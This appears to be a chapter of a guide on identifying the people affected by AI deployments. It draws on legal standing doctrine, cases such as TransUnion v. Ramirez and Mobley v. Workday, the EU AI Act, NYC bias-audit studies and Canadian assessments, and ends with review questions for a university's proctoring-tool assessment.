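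The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, gives people the right to get environmental information, have a say in environmental decisions and go to court about them. The EU and most European countries have joined it, but the US has not. Its main rights to participate belong to the *public concerned*, meaning anyone whom a decision affects or is likely to affect, or who has an interest in it. Groups that promote environmental protection count as having an interest if they meet the requirements of national law.

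The Convention differs most from the American test in how it treats associations. Countries may require an individual to show a sufficient interest or the impairment of a right before going to court, but they must treat a qualifying association as having met that condition. The conservation groups in *Lujan* lost because they could not produce a member with definite travel plans, whereas a qualifying European association can challenge a permit without producing an injured member.

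The EU's Court of Justice has stopped governments from making the national requirements too strict. Sweden once allowed only associations with at least 2,000 members to appeal against certain environmental decisions, and in 2009 the court rejected this rule because it shut out local groups. In Germany, challengers had to rely on rules that protect individuals. In a 2011 case about a planned coal power station there, the court held that an environmental association could also rely on EU rules that protect nature in the general interest, since otherwise nobody might be able to enforce them.

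The Convention's list of activities that require public participation includes power stations and other combustion plants with a heat input of at least 50 megawatts, but it does not mention data centres. A data centre with its own gas plant could easily qualify because of the plant, and one with a large bank of diesel generators might too. Assessors in Europe should therefore include local environmental associations in consultations on such a site, even if the associations themselves would not be harmed.

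### False terrorist alerts in credit files

American courts have applied the same three-part test to cases about data. The law firm Severson reproduces the Supreme Court's official summary of one such case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, sold businesses an extra check that compared only a customer's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, so anyone who shared a name with a person on the list could be flagged. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife had to buy the car in her own name.

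A group of 8,185 people with alerts in their files sued, and a jury awarded each of them more than $7,000. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the alert for only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 had standing to claim damages over their files. It compared the alerts to defamation, in which a false accusation causes harm when somebody else receives it. The other 6,332 each had an error in a file that no lender had seen, and the Court likened this to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send the alert later could support a request for a court order to prevent it, but not a claim for damages.

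Justice Thomas wrote the main dissent. In his view, Congress had given every consumer a right to careful handling of his or her own file, and TransUnion's violation of that right was enough to let consumers sue. According to the ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*, he pointed out that "injury in fact" dates only from 1970 and comes from a case about a statute, not the Constitution. He also challenged the majority's view of risk, asking how high a risk would have to be to count if TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the false alerts in seven months.

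Justice Kagan disagreed with the majority for a narrower reason. She accepted that the Constitution requires a concrete injury (Howe 2021, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*), but thought her approach would nearly always lead to the same result as Thomas's. *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* (Barker 2021) quotes her complaint that the Court had, for the first time, stopped specific people from suing when Congress had allowed them to.

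The law firm BCLP concluded that federal courts can no longer hear "no injury" class actions. That phrase is misleading if it suggests that nothing happened to the 6,332 people. Each had a file that marked them as a possible terrorist, and any of them could have lost a loan the next time a bank asked for a report. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a law review critique, argues that the Court's test for concrete injuries is badly flawed and that the justices misunderstood how privacy violations hurt people. Some of the 6,332 might also have been able to sue in state court, because states set their own rules on standing.

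An assessor working before launch should have listed all 8,185 people. Nobody could have known then whose reports a business would request, and comparing dates of birth as well as names would have protected most of them.

### Job applicants against Workday

Defining a group of affected people is harder when they don't know whether an AI system processed their data. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He and four others over 40 allege that Workday's AI recommendations discriminate against older applicants. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed them to invite others to join the age claim.

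The group consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets the last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically. The group excludes anyone whom the software sorted only by criteria the employer had chosen, because the judge reasoned that Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet. She left the two sides to work out which scores count as a recommendation. One of the tools rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and it is not obvious which of these ratings should count.

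Workday wanted a much smaller group, limited to people who were qualified for every job they sought and had never succeeded. The judge disagreed because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms rather than losing the job. An applicant who would have been rejected anyway can therefore ask the court to stop the discrimination if she plans to apply through Workday again, though she may have to show more to get damages. The supermarket chain's assessors could apply the same idea. If the chain's tool marks down people with a disability, all those it marks down belong on the list, including those who had no chance of getting the job.

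Workday also objected to notifying the group. It said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. The judge replied that a company cannot avoid sending notices on the grounds that it may have discriminated against many people. She also thought Workday could probably find them. It can see which employers have switched on its AI features, its contracts let it open applicants' data under a court order, and graduation years roughly indicate age. She treated notices on social media as a last resort.

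Rocha (2026) reposted the notice in January in *Workday Collective Action Lawsuit*. The notice's heading addresses everyone aged 40 or over who has applied through the platform since September 2020. It leaves out the condition about recommendations, which makes sense because applicants rarely know whether AI scored them. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026), the law firms that announced the notice.

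More than 15,000 did, and Workday is now using the missing information against them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it asked the judge on 10 November to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It is also opposing a separate request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says would cover millions of applicants. One of its arguments is that applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most job applications end in rejection or silence. The comparison would need rejection rates for older and younger applicants, and Workday itself says the data handed over so far do not include age.

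The judge has not ruled on any of this and will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Earlier this year she refused to dismiss the claims under California law. She also refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the federal age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The 15,000 people who joined are a poor guide to how many the software affected, because joining required seeing the notice, understanding it and acting within weeks. A deployer in the supermarket's position should also record whether the tool scored each application, what the result was and who saw it. Without that record, a rejected applicant may be unable to prove that the tool caused her injury, even if it did.

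### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The rules on who may complain to a regulator are usually looser than the rules on who may sue. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be affected. The refused loan applicant can complain that the bank never assessed its credit model, and so can her partner, a trade union, a rival bank or a retired engineer interested in the subject.

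The AI Act's right to complain is broad but weak. The authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. Approved consumer organisations have a stronger option, because they can now bring collective actions under EU law over breaches of the Act that harm consumers. Their role resembles that of environmental associations under the Aarhus Convention, but these actions help only consumers, which probably excludes job applicants.

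Article 86 is much narrower. It gives a person the right to an explanation from a deployer that has based a decision about her on a high-risk system's output. The system must be listed in Annex III, but not as a critical infrastructure system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Since the right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before the main rules for them apply in December 2027.

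The loan applicant can use Article 86, but her partner cannot, because the bank made no decision about him. He can read the bank's explanation if she shows it to him, but if they have separated since the refusal, he may never find out why they lost the flat.

Assessors can't use either article to decide who is affected, because Article 85 would put everyone on the list and Article 86 would leave only people subject to a decision. The articles are more useful for checking the deployer's plans. Assessors can note whether members of each group could get an explanation, and the deployer can offer one voluntarily where the law does not require it.

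### Writing down the injury, the link and the remedy

The American test makes a good final check, even in countries whose courts do not use it. For each group on the list, the assessors name an organisation and write down the injury, what connects it to that organisation, and what would remedy it. The table shows the results for three people from earlier examples.

| | Neighbour of the Southaven turbines | Woman shown in a fake intimate image | Partner of the refused loan applicant |
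|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The company running the turbines | The provider of the image tool | The bank |
| Injury | Noise wakes her children, and she keeps them indoors because of the exhaust | Strangers have seen a humiliating picture of her | He loses the flat and goes on paying a higher rent |
| Link | She can hear the turbines from her house, and they run without an air permit | The tool made the picture from her photo when a user asked | The bank refused the loan because of the score, and the seller found another buyer |
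| Remedy | An order to get a permit or switch the turbines off; quieter equipment | Removal, a block on new versions, and damages | A quick review while the flat is still for sale; money afterwards |
| Weakest part | The link, for exhaust that mixes with traffic fumes | The remedy, because copies survive | The link, and the lack of a law that gives him a claim |

The neighbour has the strongest case, because she resembles the people beside the North Tyger River. She still needs a separate argument for each remedy. An air permit might limit the exhaust without quieting the turbines, so she may need a different claim for the noise. Whom she sues matters even more. If she sued a hospital whose software ran in the data centre, she would fail, since the turbines would keep running even if the hospital cancelled its contract. The operator is the one who can help her, but that doesn't mean the hospital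 can leave her off its list.

People who pass the test may still not get a hearing. Bot Mutiny also mentions a complaint in which the US Justice Department asks a federal judge in Mississippi to declare that the NAACP's case cannot go ahead over the government's objection. If the department wins, neighbours who meet all three conditions could lose this way of enforcing the permit rules, even though they would still hear the turbines.

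*TransUnion* suggests that the claim of the woman in the picture depends on whether the image was published. Once other people have seen it, her injury resembles defamation or an invasion of privacy, which courts have long recognised. If the user made it in private and showed nobody, her position is less clear, although the user is a stranger who has seen it, and most of the 6,332 could not show even that. The provider may answer that the user caused the harm, but that defence would suit the maker of a simple drawing program better than a company whose system generated the picture. In many places she can also have the image removed without going to court, under the platform rules described earlier.

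The partner has lost money, so his injury is concrete, and a family connection does not prevent someone from suing. In *Lujan*, the US Supreme Court mentioned claims for *loss of consortium*, in which a husband or wife seeks compensation for an accident's effect on their life together, and treated standing in those cases as clear. But the partner lacks a law that protects him. The US statute against lending discrimination lets an "aggrieved applicant" sue for damages, and he did not apply. Ramirez's wife was in much the same position. She took on the car purchase because of a false alert about her husband, but the lawsuit covered only people with alerts in their own files.

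If someone passes the test and is missing from the list, the assessors have almost certainly made a mistake and should add that person. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that someone is unaffected, because the test exists partly to keep judges out of decisions that belong to elected politicians. In *Lujan*, the Court explained that a person who wants only what every citizen wants, such as a government that obeys the law, has to seek it through politics. That is a reason for a court to turn people away, but not for an assessor to leave them off the list, since polluted air is still harmful when a whole city breathes it.

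It also matters which part of the check a group fails. If the injury has not happened yet, the assessors can still prevent it. If nobody can prove the link between the injury and the deployment, the cause may be a missing log, which the deployer can start keeping before launch. If no remedy would help, for instance because a child has already spent years in care, the harm is irreversible and should move up the list. "No standing" is therefore not a good enough reason in an exclusion record, because people who could never take the deployer to court most need it to consider them beforehand.

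## Judging a finished assessment

Suppose a university buys an AI tool that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags possible cheating. A member of the university's governing council has a week to comment on the finished impact assessment. She didn't help trace the tool's effects, so she can't easily tell whether the list of affected people is complete. But many such lists have the same few faults, and she can spot most of them by reading the assessment.

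### Customers and users only

The university's list names students, lecturers, the exams office and the IT department. Everyone on it has a login, which is the clearest sign of this fault. The list omits the flatmate the webcam films as he walks past, and the mother who has to keep two younger children quiet for three hours in case the tool reports a second voice.

Developers often know about people like these but don't talk to them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who build AI systems, asking each mainly about one system. Of the respondents, 32% said their system affected non-users, but only 11% had involved affected non-users in its development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. By contrast, 58% had involved typical end-users.

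The gap is wider than these percentages suggest, because some of the practitioners who involved non-users didn't expect the system to affect non-users. The detailed results imply that 42 practitioners expected an effect on non-users, but only six of them involved any. Of the 37 who expected an effect on the public, three involved the public.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it. Of those who expected to affect non-users, 14% involved them, compared with 9% of those who did not. For the public, the figures were 8% and 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few practitioners involved either group that the test could have detected only a large difference. The survey is good evidence that practitioners rarely involve these groups, but weak evidence that expecting to affect them makes no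 difference.

Interviews with ten of the practitioners suggest why. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said it could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed about the product. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about the damage to the company's reputation. In the survey, the most common reason for involving people was to understand their needs, while only 11% wanted to give those affected some control. Legal requirements motivated 28%, who on average ranked them second in importance among their reasons. The law may therefore be one of the better ways to get non-users involved.

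Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, supplied 99 of the 130 participants. Overall, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and more than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who already cared about it, in which case the true figures could be even lower. The survey also covers the people who build AI systems, not the universities and other organisations that buy them.

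A team could list flatmates as affected without ever speaking to one, so the reviewer should check both who was listed and who was consulted. She should also check when the consultation took place. In the survey, the most common methods of involving people were testing a prototype (42%) and testing how easy the system was to use (41%), and none of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with users or affected non-users. If the university consulted students only by letting them try the finished tool, they could complain about its interface, but it was probably too late to ask whether the university should film their bedrooms.

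### Harms that come back to the organisation

The university's assessment lists three harms, all to the university itself: more appeals, bad publicity and a dispute with the provider. It mentions students whom the tool wrongly accuses only as a source of appeals. A reviewer can find this fault by underlining whoever is harmed in each row. If she keeps underlining the university, the document is a business risk register.

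In the comparison described earlier, Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar gap between 1,901 AI incidents and companies' filings to the SEC, the US securities regulator. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. Half of the incidents were of a type that the filings did not mention.

The filings covered 67% of system failures, meaning cases where a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They covered only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which damage the supply of reliable information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type did appear in a filing, the relevant passages mentioned harm only to the company itself. In 2018, for example, Microsoft warned that data sets might "contain biased information" and then described the possible damage to its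 own business and reputation.

The matching was generous to the companies. Two AI models independently checked a sample of 94 incidents that the filings covered, to see whether the passage described the kind of harm that had occurred. Each found that it did in 89 cases, but almost half of these matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. The 2% figure also depends on how many categories the risks are sorted into. With seven broad categories instead of 24, filings covered about 42% of social system harms, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to public information. That is still well below the 67% for system failures, so there is a gap, but its size is uncertain.

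In the study, companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the system, but in only 24% of those where they merely deployed it. This may be because deployers rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can miss risks specific to AI.

Allmendinger and colleagues use their results to argue for *double materiality*. In company reporting, a risk is material if it is important enough to disclose. Financial materiality covers risks that matter to investors, while impact materiality covers the risk that a company's activities could harm other people, even if the harm never costs the company anything. Double materiality requires companies to report both. The researchers argue that without it, harms spread across the public will go unreported.

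Reporting only to investors has a reasonable defence. The SEC exists to protect them, and other laws can protect everyone else. Serious harm to others may also eventually affect investors through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Allmendinger and colleagues reply that the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that publicity can change behaviour. They cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also suggest that authorities could fine companies for harm to the public, which would make that harm matter to investors without changing the definition.

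The defence works for a document written for investors, but an impact assessment is supposed to be about the people affected. Double materiality is therefore the right test for the university's list, whatever the SEC decides. It doesn't guarantee a good list, though. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose that risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it, so the disclosures became less informative. The university could make the same mistake by adding "possible distress to students" to every row. "A student who did nothing wrong waits six weeks for her degree" is more useful, because the university can respond to it by speeding up its appeals.

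### Only the groups a rule names

The university tested whether the tool flags men more often than women, and some ethnic groups more often than others. These are exactly the groups in the university's annual equality report, which suggests that the assessors copied a list instead of asking whom this tool is likely to harm. A student with a tic, or one who looks away from the screen to think, may be at much greater risk.

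New York City's rules on hiring tools show how a legal minimum can become normal practice. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates have needed an independent bias audit every year and must publish a summary. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, the audit "shall include but not be limited to" tests for the categories that employers report to the federal government, which are race, ethnicity and sex, so employers may test for other categories too.

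In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find by early November 2024, and almost every one reported results only for the required categories. A typical New York audit would therefore not report results for older applicants, such as those suing Workday. The paper recommends adding disability, pregnancy and age, among others. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the term "bias audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias, for race and gender.

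Some people are missing even from the groups that the audits do cover. An audit divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share it selects from the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's ratio would be 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.

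In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to the group in question. If they instead resembled the other applicants in race and sex, the share would fall to 28%, which is still enough to make a clean result doubtful.

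An employer's published audit may contain little or no data about its own applicants, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers. Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator. The university's reviewer should therefore ask whether the tests used data from the university's own students.

These findings describe employers that published an audit, which seem to be a small minority. Consumer Reports' *New Research* summarises a study in which students searched the websites of 267 employers with jobs in the city and found 14 audit reports. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because they have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tools.

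The city has done little to check them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The review called the city's system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a page on a compliance website, reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, while the city had found one. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

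Better enforcement should produce more audits, but those audits won't necessarily cover more groups, because an employer that tests only for bias by race, ethnicity and sex has met this part of the law.

### Canada's published assessments

Outsiders can read the algorithmic impact assessments of Canadian federal departments, but the form limits what they can learn. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines one completed assessment, for a tool that assesses employee reviews. The assessment begins with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, and leaves no room to explain the answers. A reviewer can't tell from a "yes" alone whose stakes the department had in mind.

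*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk. It compares the assessment and an official peer review of the system with what visa applicants wrote on Reddit. It found that waiting and uncertainty had serious consequences for applicants, and that the assessment did not adequately capture them. Delay can also harm people who never applied, such as an applicant's sister in Toronto who has to decide whether to postpone her wedding. An assessment that considers only the final decision will probably miss her. The university's assessment has the same fault if it covers the flag and the verdict but not the weeks between them.

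People who get a visa quickly have less reason to write about it on Reddit, so the posts cannot show how common these problems are. A reviewer with little time can still use them, because an hour of reading complaints about a similar system may turn up an effect missing from the assessment.

Canada also launched a public register of government AI systems in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. The fields they describe include a system's primary users, its developer and its data sources, but not the people it affects. They classed 86% of the systems as internal tools for making government more efficient. "Internal" can mislead, because a tool that only officials use can still affect people outside the government. Without a field for affected people, a refugee organisation can't search the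 register for systems that affect refugees. But a register is only an inventory, so the missing field doesn't prove that departments overlooked anyone.

Nobody seems to have counted how often Canada's published assessments name relatives, other third parties or downstream agents. Existing studies suggest only what the forms make it easy for departments to leave out.

### The case for a short list

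The university's assessors might reply that they kept the list short on purpose. Interviews and tests take time and money, and too many demands could stop an organisation from using a helpful tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that New York's law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. If those employers' recruiters discriminate more than the software would have, some applicants are worse off.

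This is a problem, but a long list of affected groups did not cause it, since the law names only a few. The employers may have objected to paying an auditor or publishing the results. Adding flatmates to the university's list would take a minute. Interviewing them would take longer, and the university can decide separately whether the possible harm justifies the interviews.

The argument that long lists are unmanageable is stronger for statistics. New York lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reason is that if a group has only two applicants, one more rejection changes its selection rate by 50 percentage points. In practice, auditors often left out Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

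But a minimum number of people would work better for this limit than a percentage. An employer with 10,000 applicants may now leave out a group of 199, although that is enough people to detect a large gap. If the tool selected half of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. An employer with 100 applicants has to report on a group of two, which reveals almost nothing. For groups below the minimum, the assessors could combine several years of data or read the individual cases.

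Defenders of short lists also value legal certainty. An employer that knows exactly which groups to test can show that it has complied, whereas the meaning of "anyone affected" is open to argument. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, stresses that compliance has become complicated as states and cities add their own rules on AI in employment.

New York's law remains uncertain despite its short list. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, and that they leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even the impact ratio causes confusion. It compares each group with the most successful one, so it can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied reported at least one ratio above 1.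 Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe building software to carry out the audits and still having problems with the choice of groups, the metrics and the reliability of the data.

A clean audit doesn't protect an employer from other laws either. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment, and the act also covers characteristics such as age and disability. A company that hires in both places needs to test for more kinds of discrimination than New York requires.

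The assessors can therefore justify interviewing or testing only a few groups, but they should have considered many more. If they left out flatmates after deciding that blurring the background would protect them, the exclusion record should include that reason, and the reviewer can ask for a demonstration of the blurring.

### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer will learn more by checking how the assessors made the list of affected people as well as who is on it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an outside review that does both, with interview questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the communities a system affects. They tried it on two systems, one of which allocates housing help, and discussed it with six experts. The early results are encouraging but don't yet show that such reviews reduce harm.

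The council member has no time for a full review of this kind, but she could phone one person on the list and one missing from it. She can also ask the assessors the questions below. If their answer about a single group is worrying, she can ask them to add that group. If they can't say how they made the list, she should send the whole assessment back.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Who on the list has never used the tool? | Nobody |
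| Who suffers the harm in each row? | Usually the university |
| Why did you test these groups? | A rule named them, and we looked no further |
| How many people did the tests leave out because of missing data or small numbers? | We didn't count |
| Whose data did you test the tool on? | The provider's other customers, or invented cases |
| What happens to people while they wait for a decision? | We assessed only the decision |
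| When did you first speak to someone outside the university? | After we had signed the contract |
| What did you change because of what they told you? | Nothing |
| Which groups did you leave out, and why? | None that we can remember |
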